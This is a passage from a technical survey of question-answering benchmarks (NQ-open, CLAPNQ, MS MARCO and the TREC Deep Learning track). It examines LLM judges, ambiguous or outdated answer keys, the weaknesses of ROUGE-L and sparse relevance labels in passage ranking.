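Wang and colleagues then used GPT-3.5 as a judge and compared its verdicts with human ones. It agreed with the human marker on 93.6% of the short answers from DPR + FiD, close to the 96.3% that a second human achieved. On Bing Chat's long answers it agreed only 69.5% of the time, less than the 82.3% achieved by checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text. The judge gave Bing Chat the lowest score of the five systems (54.1%), although the humans gave it the highest.

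Both teams used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the judge and got opposite errors on long answers. The judge was too lenient with zero-shot InstructGPT in the first study and too strict with Bing Chat in the second. The two studies used different prompts and graded different answers. Wang and colleagues found that the judge was very sensitive to its prompt. Asking it to reason step by step raised its agreement with humans on Bing Chat from 69.5% to 80.4% but lowered it on DPR + FiD from 93.6% to 90.2%. Asking it to give reasons for its verdicts made it worse on all five systems. An LLM judge's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model and prompt produced it.

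These error rates are a poor guide to current models, since both judges are years out of date. Even in 2023, replacing InstructGPT with GPT-4 as the judge cut the number of accepted answers with unsupported content from 30 to 9. But GPT-4 still rejected 137 of the 493 correct answers, hardly fewer than the 149 that InstructGPT rejected. Both did poorly on list questions, ambiguous questions and questions with a wrong reference answer. A more capable judge won't necessarily solve these problems, because the fault is in the answer key the judge has to follow.

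Letting the judge rely on its own knowledge creates a different problem. For a question about who was the first chief minister of West Bengal, the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. A system answered Bidhan Chandra Roy, and GPT-3.5 marked that correct. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge drew on what it had learned in training and overlooked the reference.

### Questions with more than one right answer

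Some disputes about marking arise because the question is ambiguous. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976. Kamalloo and colleagues give this as an example of a plausible but false answer, but the 1976 ceremony honoured films from 1975, so many people would consider it correct.

Min and colleagues measured how often questions in NQ-open have more than one answer. They gave crowdworkers 14,042 of the questions and a search box limited to English Wikipedia. The workers looked for every plausible answer and, if they found several, rewrote the question into versions that each had only one. For the development and test questions, two people did this separately and a third checked their work. About half of the development questions and 56% of the test questions had more than one answer.

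The question "when did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out" has two answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. In a sample of 100 items, the most common source of ambiguity was a question like this one, which could refer to more than one event (39%). In 23%, a name was unclear, as with the two American football players called Clay Matthews. In 16%, the kind of answer was unclear, so that "who sings" a song could mean the band or its lead singer.

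The figure of over half depends on which answers count as plausible. Few people who ask when a film came out want the date of its premiere. Two workers given the same question also often found different sets of answers (their average F1 was 60.8), although the checkers accepted everything both had found for 76% of the questions. So the share of questions that would confuse someone trying to help is probably lower, but a system that gives a reasonable answer different from the reference is still marked wrong.

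Ambiguity in the questions seems to lower scores by more than a few points, though the evidence comes from a tiny sample. Min and colleagues read 50 of their best model's predictions, and on the 20 questions with a single answer it got 13 right, or 65%. A version of the same model scored 42% on NQ-open as a whole.

The study also found mistakes in the original answers. For 29.4% of the development questions, the new answers did not include the original one. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these cases and found that the original answer was wrong in 26% of them. For example, one question asks who was the first person to enter the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The original answer is John Fitch, who entered in 2006, but Thomas Edison entered in 1973. If the sample is typical, roughly 8% of the development questions have a wrong original answer.

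One way to fix the scoring is to ask for all the answers and calculate F1 over the list. If a question has two answers and the system gives one, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. Min and colleagues' best model scored 35.9 on the test set by this measure. On development questions with several answers, its recall was 25.3%, mostly because it gave too few answers.

Other researchers have built on the same questions:

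- ASQA asks for a short text that covers every reading. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, give the example of who ruled France in 1830. A good answer explains that Charles X abdicated that year and Louis-Philippe succeeded him.
- CAmbigNQ, which *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) introduced, has 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a question that the system could ask the user in return.

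A good assistant would often ask for clarification, but such replies are hard to score. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity visible in the wording from ambiguity that only someone who knows the subject would notice. "Who won?" is an example of the first kind, and the only sensible reply is a general request for more detail. The study leaves such questions out when it scores the quality of replies, because there is no set of specific interpretations to check against. The second kind is harder to notice. Min and colleagues trained a model to detect ambiguity from the question alone, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common verdict.

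### Questions whose answers have changed

The answers in Natural Questions date from about 2018. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) estimate from human labels that roughly 16.5% of NQ-open questions depend on when or where someone asks them. The answer to "who made the most three point shots in the NBA" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. The answer to "when was the last time states were created" is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria. Because annotators had often rejected questions with an unstated location, Zhang and Choi made questions like this one by deleting place names from existing questions.

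Outdated answers in the key can make a system with newer documents look worse than it is. Todd Frazier is the key's answer for who hit the most home runs in baseball's Home Run Derby, but in 2020 Min and colleagues' annotators answered Joc Pederson. On questions like this one, a retrieval-augmented system with a current copy of Wikipedia should give a different answer from the key, and a model that has memorised the 2018 facts will score higher.

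Zhang and Choi collected new answers in early 2021 and tested whether updating the documents was enough to update the system. They took DPR, trained on the old questions and answers, and replaced its December 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from February 2021. On 209 questions whose answers had changed, its accuracy rose only from 7.2% to 11.5%. With the new copy, it scored 26.6% on 267 questions whose answers had stayed the same.

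The search was only part of the problem. With the new copy, the top 50 passages contained the current answer for 60.3% of the changed questions, but the system still answered only 11.5% of them correctly. Further training on newer answers raised this to 17.2%. A present-day language model may well use fresh passages better than DPR did, but NQ-open can't test this because its answers are fixed. Wang and colleagues deleted the time-dependent questions, which keeps the marking fair but removes the questions for which people most need retrieval.

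Questions with a false premise, such as the one about the stock symbol of Mars candy, are mostly missing from NQ-open because they have no short answer. Some may remain in the test set, where one annotator's answer was enough to keep a question. Zhang and Choi also set such questions aside. A high score on NQ-open is therefore no evidence that a system will correct a user's mistaken assumption.

### CLAPNQ: longer answers and a test of refusal

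The most direct repair uses questions that NQ-open discarded. *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) takes those with a long answer but no short one. It is meant to test a whole retrieval-augmented system, and its answers are two or three sentences long and supported by a known passage.

The dataset excludes tables and lists and keeps only passages of more than five sentences. Seven professional annotators worked in two rounds. In the first, one annotator selected the sentences in the passage that answered the question and wrote a concise answer from them, with copying allowed. If the selected sentences were not next to each other, the question went to a second annotator, who could keep the answer or change it. Only questions that went through both rounds entered the final dataset, so most answers combine separate parts of a passage. The answers average 57 words, about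 a third of the passage's length.

CLAPNQ has 4,946 questions, 2,555 with an answer and 2,391 without. The unanswerable ones come from questions that Google's annotators left blank. The researchers chose them so that their opening question words occur in the same proportions as in the answerable ones, which removes one cue that lets a system guess from the question alone whether it has an answer. Each unanswerable question comes with a random passage from the Wikipedia page that Google paired with it. The dataset has its own corpus of 178,891 passages from 4,293 pages.

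The questions still have the oddities of real searches. For "what is the story of call of duty zombie", the reference answer describes the setting of the game *Black Ops III* and mentions that it has a Zombies mode, but includes little of the story.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested each part separately and then the whole system. In the search test, BM25 found the right passage in its first ten results for 64% of the answerable test questions, and the best embedding models did so for 88%. The embedding models probably had an advantage, because their training data included Natural Questions. The corpus is also far smaller than the 13 million blocks that Lee and colleagues searched.

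In the writing test, each model got the question and the right passage, or the random passage if the question was unanswerable. In the test of the full pipeline, it got the three best passages from a search instead. The table gives ROUGE-L against the reference answers for answerable questions, and the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer, both on the test set:

| Model | ROUGE-L, right passage | ROUGE-L, three retrieved | Refusals, one passage | Refusals, three retrieved |
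|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.4 | not tested | 22.2% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.3 | 35.0 | 31.3% | 20.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.4 | 29.4 | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| FLAN-T5-Large, trained on CLAPNQ | 57.8 | 41.6 | 86.8% | 45.9% |

The general-purpose models rarely refused, even when the passage had nothing to do with the question. Rosenthal and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I don't know", so they may have missed some that were worded differently. They tested models available in 2024, and current ones may behave very differently. But NQ-open could not have revealed the problem in any model, because it has no questions that a model should refuse.

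ROUGE-L is a poor measure of answer quality here. Copying out the entire passage scores 49.2, which beats every model except the one trained on the full CLAPNQ training set. GPT-4's answers averaged 797 characters, against about 300 for the reference answers, and the extra length alone lowers its score. The trained model, a much smaller one from Google, had learned to match the expected length and copy from the passage. Trained on only 200 examples, the same model scored 40.5, about the same as GPT-3.5 with no such training. It refused 92% of the unanswerable questions, but also too many answerable ones.

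Every model's results fell when the passages came from a search, and the trained model's fell most. Part of the trained model's drop in refusals is a marking error, because a search through 4,293 pages may find an answer that the original page lacked. Human annotators checked ten of the questions labelled unanswerable and judged that the search had found relevant passages for five, yet a system that answered those five would lose credit.

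The researchers also trained versions of the model on retrieved passages. These refused at least 81% of the unanswerable test questions but answered only a little over half of the answerable ones. Giving the models five passages instead of three did not help, because the extra passages added more irrelevant text.

The annotators also rated answers to 40 answerable questions in each setting from 1 to 4 for faithfulness (whether the passages supported the answer) and appropriateness (whether it looked like a correct reply to the question). With the right passage, the trained model scored 3.7 on both, and GPT-3.5 scored 3.3 for faithfulness and 3.6 for appropriateness. With retrieved passages, the trained model's answers stayed faithful (3.8) but became less appropriate (3.2), because it followed the passages even when they were the wrong ones. GPT-3.5's answers stayed appropriate (3.6) but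 became less faithful (3.0). The annotators had also written the reference answers, so they may have favoured the trained model's style.

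## MS MARCO as a test of written answers

In MS MARCO, human editors wrote the answers, whereas the annotators of Natural Questions could only mark parts of a page. Each question comes with about ten web passages, some useful and some not, so the input looks much like the prompt of a retrieval-augmented system. This format seems well suited to testing a generator, but the scores are hard to interpret, mainly because an answer scores higher when it uses the same words as one particular editor.

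### How Microsoft built the dataset

Bajaj and colleagues sampled queries from Bing's logs. They used a classifier they had trained on human-labelled queries to remove searches that were not questions, such as attempts to reach a particular website. They kept short queries, which Natural Questions excludes, so a question about Barack Obama's age may read "barack obama age". About 28% of the questions contain none of the usual question words.

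For each question, Bing retrieved web pages, and software extracted about ten passages from them. An editor read the passages, marked the ones that helped and wrote an answer using only what they contained. The researchers encouraged editors to write in whole sentences. If no passage contained the answer, the editor marked none of them.

A second editor checked the answers to about 17% of the questions, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MSMARCO*, and rewrote an answer if its grammar was poor, if it copied too much from a passage, or if it made no sense on its own. For the query "tablespoon in cup", the first editor wrote "16" and the second changed this to "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." Microsoft wanted answers that a smart speaker could read aloud.

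The first release, in December 2016, had 100,000 questions. The current version, 2.1, dates from April 2018 and has 1,010,916 questions, 8,841,823 passages and 182,669 rewritten answers. It also fixed a leak in version 2.0, where Microsoft had already published a small portion of the test answers.

Another classifier labeled 53% of the questions as asking for a description, 26% for a number, 9% for an entity, 6% for a place and 6% for a person. Over half therefore have no single name or number as the answer, and NQ-open mostly leaves out such questions.

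The dataset card includes one full example, the question "what county is columbus city in". The ten passages describe places called Columbus in Minnesota, Indiana, Georgia and Ohio. The question does not specify a state, but the editor marked a passage about the Indiana city, and the reference answer is "Columbus is a city in Bartholomew County."

### The two writing tasks

Microsoft set two tasks that involve writing an answer. In one, which Bajaj and colleagues call the novice task and the leaderboard lists as Question Answering, the system first decides whether the passages contain the answer. It then writes an answer if they do, and otherwise should reply "No Answer Present". *Multi-Style Generative Reading Comprehension* (Nishida, Saito and colleagues, 2019) reports that 38% of the training questions and 45% of the development questions have no answer in their passages.

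In the second task, called intermediate or Natural Language Generation, the answer must make sense to someone who has seen neither the question nor the passages. The reference answers are the rewritten ones, so every question in this task has an answer.

Both tasks use ROUGE-L as the main score and BLEU-1 alongside it. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of words in the system's answers that also occur in the reference answers, with a penalty if the answers are too short overall. The leaderboard excludes unanswerable questions from both scores, according to the project's description on GitHub, *MSMARCO*. A separate F1 measures how well the system distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

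The two scores can move in opposite directions because ROUGE-L is an average over questions, while BLEU pools the words of all the answers. A one-word answer counts as much as a long one in ROUGE-L and hardly at all in BLEU. Tan, Wei and colleagues (2017) saw this effect in *S-Net* when they started with a component that only copies text from a passage and added one that writes an answer. ROUGE-L rose from 0.415 to 0.452, but BLEU-1 fell slightly, from 0.441 to 0.438. Much of the gain came from yes/no questions, where "yes" or "no" often doesn't appear in any passage.

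The first version of MS MARCO was still largely a test of copying. Tan and colleagues found that some stretch of text in the passages matched the reference answer exactly for 64% of the development questions, and closely for another 20%. *Multi-span Style Extraction for Generative Reading Comprehension* (2020) found that the answers rewritten by the second editors match a single stretch of a passage much less often than the ordinary answers do, and concluded that the rewritten answers are a better test of systems that write.

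### Baselines and human scores

Bajaj and colleagues tested some simple systems on the first version of MS MARCO. A network that saw only the question got a ROUGE-L of 0.089, and one that also used the passages got 0.119. Answering with the whole passage that best matched the reference answer scored 0.351, but no real system could do this because it requires seeing the reference answer.

Microsoft's human baseline on the first version was 0.470. A system from the Chinese company Yuanfudao passed it with 0.497 in March 2018, about 15 months after that version's release. By then Microsoft was replacing the dataset with a larger one.

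For version 2.1, the researchers measured human performance differently. The five editors who had done best on a set of audit questions each answered the same 1,427 questions, and the researchers kept only the answer to each question with the highest ROUGE-L against the reference. If one editor wrote "16" and another wrote a whole sentence, only the one closer to the reference counted. The selected answers scored 0.737 on the first task and 0.630 on the second.

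The final leaderboards, which Microsoft still displays, give a very different human score for the first task:

| Task | Human ROUGE-L in the paper | Human ROUGE-L on the leaderboard | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | not given | 0.470 | 0.497 (March 2018) |
| Question Answering, version 2.1 | 0.737 | 0.539 | 0.540 (June 2019) |
| Natural Language Generation, version 2.1 | 0.630 | 0.632 | 0.498 (December 2019) |

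The unanswerable questions probably explain the gap between the two human scores. Bajaj and colleagues included them in the human test, and an editor who correctly writes "No Answer Present" gets a perfect score of 1. If 45% of the 1,427 questions had no answer, as in the development set, and at least one of the five editors recognised this 98% of the time, the combined score would be 0.55 × 0.539 + 0.45 × 0.98 ≈ 0.737. The scores of Microsoft's own baseline model, which always gives an answer, also fit this explanation. It scored 0.240 on the leaderboard but 0.150 in the paper. The two human scores almost agree on the second task, which has no unanswerable questions.

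Whether machines matched people on the first task depends on which human score one uses. A system from Alibaba passed the leaderboard's human score by 0.001 in June 2019. The system had one try per question, while the human score uses the best of five, so in that respect the comparison favours the humans. But systems could learn the editors' habits of wording from hundreds of thousands of training answers, which raises ROUGE-L scores, so matching the human score is weak evidence that a system understands the passages as well as a person does.

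On the second task, no system came close to the human group. Microsoft closed both leaderboards in October 2020, explaining that neither task had seen large improvements in quality in the previous year and that its small team wanted to focus on the search tasks.

### How good the reference answers are

Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who had measured how much their own annotators disagreed, criticised the MS MARCO researchers for not discussing variability or reporting any measure of annotation quality, both of which they considered critical.

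The 2018 revision of the MS MARCO paper, which appeared shortly before Natural Questions, contains the closest thing to a reply. Bajaj and colleagues write that they continuously audited the editors' work for accuracy and checked that editors followed the guidelines. They add that editors sometimes found questions hard, especially on subjects they didn't know. But they don't report an error rate or how often two editors agreed.

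Even the closest of five answers from the best editors scored only 0.63 against the rewritten references, so people who read the same passages word their answers quite differently. The score doesn't measure how often the references are wrong, but some are clearly poor. Tan and colleagues quote a question about why "conversion" occurs in the body. The passage describes the symptoms of conversion disorder, and the reference answer, "Due to symptoms in the body", mistakes the symptoms for the cause.

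Because wording varies, Microsoft's researchers also scored a subset of questions with several reference answers using a modified version of BLEU that accounts for the editors' different phrasings. The network that used the passages was almost level with the best single passage by ordinary BLEU (0.340 against 0.359), but far behind by the modified version (0.341 against 0.453). The whole dataset has 1,026,758 different answers for 1,010,916 questions, so a system usually has just one wording to match.

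### What the score shows about long answers

As a formula, ROUGE-L is 2*s* / (*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the lengths of the answer and the reference and *s* is the number of words they share in order. The rewritten reference for "tablespoon in cup" has seven words, "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." Possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Shared words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
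| There are 12 tablespoons in a cup. | No | 6 | 0.86 |
| A US cup holds 16 tablespoons. In Australia, where a tablespoon is 20 ml and a cup is 250 ml, the figure is 12 and a half. | Yes | 5 | 0.29 |
| 16 | Yes | 1 | 0.25 |

The wrong answer scores about three times as high as either correct one because most of the words in the reference only repeat the question. The second answer is probably the most useful of the three, but it loses points for the extra information.

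Extra length alone also lowers the score, as it did for GPT-4 on CLAPNQ. The rewritten answers average about 17 words. A 100-word reply to a question with a 17-word reference can score at most 2 × 17 / (100 + 17) = 0.29, even if it contains the reference word for word. Many current models write at that length unless told otherwise, so a low score may only mean that the prompt didn't ask for a short answer.

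Nishida and colleagues, at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, measured how much style alone can matter. They trained their system, Masque, to write in either the ordinary or the rewritten style, depending on a marker at the start of the answer. Everything else about the system stayed the same:

| Masque's answer style | ROUGE-L on Question Answering | ROUGE-L on Natural Language Generation |
|---|---|---|
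| Ordinary | 0.522 | 0.285 |
| Rewritten | 0.489 | 0.496 |

On the second task, the change of style raised the score by 0.21, more than the gap between the best system and the human group. On the first task, the wrong style lowered the score much less, probably because the editors had been encouraged to write whole sentences from the start, so many ordinary reference answers resemble the rewritten ones.

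ROUGE-L also penalises a system for pointing out that a question is ambiguous. For the question about Columbus, "Columbus is in Franklin County, Ohio" scores 0.62 against the reference about Bartholomew County. A more careful reply, "Columbus, Indiana is in Bartholomew County, but Columbus, Ohio is in Franklin County. Which do you mean?", scores 0.42, although only this reply contains the editor's answer.

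An LLM judge would be less sensitive to wording but would still depend on the answer key, as with NQ-open. For a present-day model, the passages may be more useful than the reference answers because they allow two tests of grounding. A person or an LLM judge can check each claim in the model's answer against the ten passages, whatever the answer's length or style, and the unanswerable questions show whether the model says so when the passages lack the answer.

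This check is limited because the "No Answer Present" label usually depends on one editor's reading of ten passages, and editors can miss answers. A model that answers correctly from memory would also fail the check, although the user might be satisfied.

### Taking the passages away

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. One of their tests used MS MARCO's questions and rewritten answers without the passages. Their system instead searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. DPR retrieved the chunks, and BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, generated the answers. The researchers trained both models together on the questions and answers.

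| System | What it could use | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Only the question | 0.382 | 0.416 |
| RAG-Sequence | Passages it retrieved from Wikipedia | 0.408 | 0.442 |
| Best earlier system | The passages supplied with MS MARCO | 0.498 | 0.499 |

Lewis and colleagues found it impressive that their system came close to the best earlier one, since many of the questions cannot be answered as the reference expects without the original passages. They give the example "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?", where the reference answer depends on the page Bing found at the time. Other questions ask about things that Wikipedia doesn't cover, so the generator has to rely on what it learned in training.

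BART alone, with no documents, reached more than three quarters of the best earlier score. Some of that must come from knowledge gained in training, but much of it probably comes from sentence form, because a model that has learned to turn "tablespoon in cup" into "There are … tablespoons in a cup" gets most of the credit even without the number. Searching Wikipedia raised ROUGE-L by only 0.026. Lewis and colleagues also read samples of the output and judged that their system invented facts less often than BART. If so, accuracy could have improved much more than ROUGE-L did.

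For repeating the test with a search step, MS MARCO's own 8.8 million passages are a better corpus than Wikipedia because the editors used them. With Wikipedia, a low score could come from the retriever, the generator, the wording or a corpus that lacks the answer.

Researchers continued to score generative models against these answers after the leaderboards closed. Wizwand's *Generative Question Answering on MsMARCO (dev)*, a page that tracks published results, lists models based on GPT-2 and BART up to April 2022. It also lists a "RAG" system at 0.572, far above the 0.408 that Lewis and colleagues reported. The two figures almost certainly come from different set-ups, so an MS MARCO score for written answers means little unless the reader knows which references the researchers used and whether the system received the passages.

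### Licence

Microsoft's terms limit the MS MARCO datasets to non-commercial research. The company provides the data free of charge but grants no licence or other intellectual property rights, and warns that it may not own the rights in the underlying web documents. The Hugging Face card nevertheless lists the licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which permits commercial use. The label may come from a misreading, because Microsoft applies that licence to the documentation and other content of its code repository, and the datasets have separate terms. A company that tests a commercial product on MS MARCO therefore can't safely rely on the card.

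## MS MARCO as a test of search: one marked passage among millions

The editors who wrote MS MARCO's answers also marked the passages they had used. In October 2018 Microsoft released files that turned these marks, stored in a field called "is_selected", into a search benchmark. The passages from all the questions were pooled into one corpus of 8.8 million, and systems had to rank the marked passage for each question as high as possible. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking task as a new idea in 2018 that was not part of the original plan. By 2021 ranking had drawn more attention than any other task built on the data.

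### From reading marks to a ranking task

In the basic version, a system gets a question and 1,000 passages that BM25 picked from the corpus, and has to put the passages in a better order. It may instead search the whole corpus itself. The official score is MRR@10. There are 502,939 training questions, 6,980 development questions and 6,837 test questions, and Microsoft keeps the marks for the test questions private.

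The 1,000 candidates limit the score a system can get on the basic version. The editors chose from passages that Bing had found, and BM25 does not always find the same ones. *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) reports that for about 1,242 of the 6,980 development questions, none of the 1,000 candidates is a marked passage. A system that only reorders the candidates therefore can't score above 5,738 / 6,980, or about 0.82.

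Scores started far below that. The first official baseline, in November 2018, got 0.167 on the test questions. In January 2019 a system using BERT scored much higher, and in September 2020 RocketQA, from the Chinese company Baidu, reached 0.439.

Editors marked passages as a by-product of writing answers, which limits what the marks can show. An editor saw only about ten passages per question, in the order Bing had ranked them, and averaged two and a half minutes per question. Editors did not have to mark every good passage. When Bajaj and colleagues released the ranking data, they warned that other passages in the corpus probably also contain the answers. Craswell and colleagues' 2023 overview adds that one should "in no way" expect the marked passage to be the best one.

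Ninety-four percent of the development questions have only one marked passage, and none has more than four. No passage is marked as wrong, but the scoring treats every unmarked passage as wrong.

### A better passage can lower the score

One development question is "what are the steps to a waltz dance". The marked passage refers to a missing diagram and lists only the leader's steps. An unmarked passage explains the full box step, including the three steps in its forward half and the three in its backward half. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) showed both passages to a crowdworker, who preferred the unmarked one.

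If system A ranks the marked passage first, and system B ranks a better unmarked passage first and the marked one second, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. If B also ranked two more good unmarked passages above the marked one, its score would fall to 0.25.

The difference may not matter for a generator that reads the top five passages. Conversely, a retriever that finds five good passages but misses the marked one scores 0 on both MRR@10 and Recall@5, even though the generator could still write a correct answer.

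### How many good passages have no mark

Three groups of researchers have tried to measure the problem, and all of them found a lot of unmarked relevant passages.

In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) read the passages that their retriever ranked highest for 100 questions but the editors had not marked. About 70% answered the question or were highly relevant to it.

Arabzadeh and colleagues tested a ranker on all 6,980 development questions. It ran BM25 first and then reordered the results with two BERT models, and by then it was only 30th on the leaderboard. It put a marked passage first for 1,868 questions and an unmarked passage first for the other 5,112. For each of these 5,112, a crowdworker saw the ranker's top passage and the marked passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that "best answers the question". The workers chose the ranker's passage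 2,996 times, or 58.6%.

The researchers call this finding "better than perfect". A system that always ranked the marked passage first would score 1 on the leaderboard, but people would prefer the first result from a system that scored about 0.38.

The workers' choices were noisy. As a check, the researchers took the 1,868 questions where the ranker and the editors agreed, and had workers compare the agreed passage with the ranker's second choice. Workers preferred the agreed passage only 65.7% of the time. If that passage was always better, they chose wrongly about a third of the time. Random mistakes at that rate pull any result towards 50%, so the ranker's passage may have been better in roughly three quarters of the disagreements. This estimate is rough because many pairs contained two good answers and some questions have several meanings. For "what is ladder move", the marked passage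 is about careers and the one the worker preferred is about programming industrial machines.

Mackenzie, Petri and Moffat (2021), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection*, did a much smaller check by hand. They used the marked passage as a search query, assuming that passages similar to a good answer are often good answers too, and read the results at ranks 1, 2 and 10 for 20 questions. The passage at rank 1 was nearly always the marked one. At rank 2, 16 of the 20 passages answered the question about as well as the marked passage or better, and at rank 10, 14 did. Matching the marked passage is sometimes a low standard, since for the query "idaho definition of signed" neither passage was any help.

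All three studies looked at passages that a good search system had ranked highly, so their percentages don't apply to the corpus as a whole. But the score depends on the passages near the top of the list.

### Does the order of the systems change?

Relevant passages left unmarked would matter less if they lowered every system's score by the same amount, because a leaderboard only needs to rank systems correctly. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

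Mackenzie and colleagues recalculated the scores of 75 systems on the development questions after declaring extra passages relevant, from one to 20 per question. They chose the extra passages by similarity to the marked one, using BM25, a neural retriever or a combination of both. The scores changed a lot, but the order of the systems changed little. A version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top systems stayed above 0.9 even with 20 extra passages.

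Arabzadeh and colleagues replaced the marked passages for 500 questions. For each question, they collected the top passage from each of 12 leaderboard systems, plus a marked passage, and had crowdworkers compare the passages in pairs. The passage preferred in the most comparisons became the new marked passage. In 46 cases the preferences among three passages formed a cycle, and the researchers kept all three. Crowdworkers preferred the original marked passages in only 46.6% of their comparisons.

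They then scored 16 systems with both sets of marks. The table shows some of them:

| System | Place on the leaderboard | MRR@10, original marks | MRR@10, new marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 3rd | 0.401 | 0.507 |
| Run B | 4th | 0.395 | 0.564 |
| Run C | 5th | 0.388 | 0.583 |
| Run F | 11th | 0.370 | 0.570 |
| Run I (the ranker in the first experiment) | 30th | 0.354 | 0.546 |
| Run K | 81st | 0.298 | 0.366 |
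| *Original marked passage always first* | | 1 | 0.332 |

Kendall's τ between the two orders was 0.65, so about 82% of the pairs of systems stayed in the same order. Weak systems stayed near the bottom, but the order at the top changed. The system in 30th place overtook the one in third, and 12 of the 16 systems outscored the imaginary perfect system.

The new marks have their own bias, because they could only come from passages that one of the 12 systems had ranked first or an editor had marked. To test for this, the researchers removed the passages that one of the most improved systems had contributed, and its relative gain remained. The researchers could not get the results of RocketQA, the leader at the time.

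The two studies probably disagree because they chose the extra passages differently. Mackenzie and colleagues added passages that resemble the marked one, and a system that ranks the marked passage highly will tend to rank those highly too. Their method therefore can't easily detect a system that finds a better answer in different words, as Arabzadeh and colleagues' method can. So the leaderboard can separate strong systems from weak ones, but small differences near the top may reflect the editors' choices more than search quality.

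As a fix, Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest that whenever a new system ranks an unmarked passage first, people compare it with the current marked passage. The better of the two would become the marked passage. This needs only one comparison for each new passage.

### The defence: thorough judging of fewer questions

The ranking task's creators knew about the missing marks and checked the results in two ways. The first, in a 2021 paper by Craswell and colleagues, tested whether the leading systems had just been lucky with the questions. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples of the test questions, with repeats allowed, and ranked the systems again on each. The top passage-ranking system came first in 72.7% of the samples and never below third. They also split the questions into random halves 100 times and compared every pair of systems on both halves. About 91% of the time, the halves agreed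 on which system was better and on whether the difference was statistically significant.

This shows that the results don't depend much on which questions are in the test. It can't show whether the marks are good, because every sample uses the same marks. Craswell and colleagues themselves raised the concern that a neural model with half a million training questions might learn the quirks of the marks, and that its improvement "would vanish" if people judged the passages slightly differently.

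The second check was the Deep Learning track at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference. TREC is a yearly exercise in which research groups submit search results for assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, to judge. The track ran from 2019 to 2023 and used MS MARCO's corpus and training marks, but NIST judged the results itself.

Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*, describe the procedure for the first year. Groups submitted results for 200 questions, and NIST selected 52 of them for judging. The assessors first judged the top ten passages from every submission, along with the marked passages. Software then used their verdicts to suggest further passages that were likely to be relevant, and the assessors continued until most of what they saw was irrelevant. They graded each passage on a four-point scale:

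- 3: the passage is about the question and contains the exact answer.
- 2: it has some answer, but unclear or buried in other material.
- 1: it is on the subject but doesn't answer the question.
- 0: it has nothing to do with the question.

NIST dropped nine questions. Three had fewer than three relevant passages, and six had so many that the assessors could not be confident of having found most of them. That left 43 questions and 9,260 judgements, or about 215 per question. MS MARCO's editors usually marked one relevant passage per question, but if grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, the median among these 43 questions is 28, and one question has 219.

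The official score was NDCG@10. It adds up credit for every relevant passage in the top ten, with more credit for higher grades and higher positions, then divides the total by the highest total possible.

The best submission shows how much the missing marks can lower a score. Its reciprocal rank on the 43 questions was 0.46 by MS MARCO's marks and 0.93 by NIST's judgements, for the same results. It nearly always put a relevant passage first, but the leaderboard would have shown this about half the time at most. NIST had favoured questions on which the typical system did not rank the marked item first, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

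The 2019 overview found general agreement between the two ways of scoring, and some large exceptions. These are four of the 36 passage-ranking submissions it lists, with their positions in brackets:

| Submission | Reciprocal rank, MS MARCO marks | NDCG@10, NIST judgements |
|---|---|---|
| idst_bert_p1 | 0.464 (1st) | 0.765 (1st) |
| ICT-BERT2 | 0.385 (6th) | 0.665 (18th) |
| p_exp_rm3_bert | 0.358 (12th) | 0.742 (4th) |
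| Plain BM25 | 0.240 (23rd) | 0.506 (33rd) |

Part of the difference comes from the measures, since reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first relevant passage, while NDCG@10 scores the top ten results. NDCG@10 is more informative when a generator reads several passages.

The agreement later weakened. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) gives Kendall's τ for the related task of ranking whole documents as 0.69 in 2019, 0.46 in 2020 and 0.43 in 2021. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the same order fell from about 85% to about 72%. The overview suggests that when Microsoft moved the old marks to a new version of the corpus, some may have ended up on irrelevant passages. This can't explain the fall in 2020, when the track still used the old version. Some groups may by then have trained on NIST's 2019 judgements, which would have helped them at TREC but not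 on the leaderboard.

Craswell and colleagues' 2021 paper reports a similar test of the document leaderboard. Every submission had to include results for 45 TREC questions that did not count towards the public score. The leading system out of about forty ranked fourth on these questions by MRR with MS MARCO's marks, and fifth with NIST's judgements. Most of the drop occurred with MS MARCO's marks still in use, so the small number of questions is probably a larger cause than the marks.

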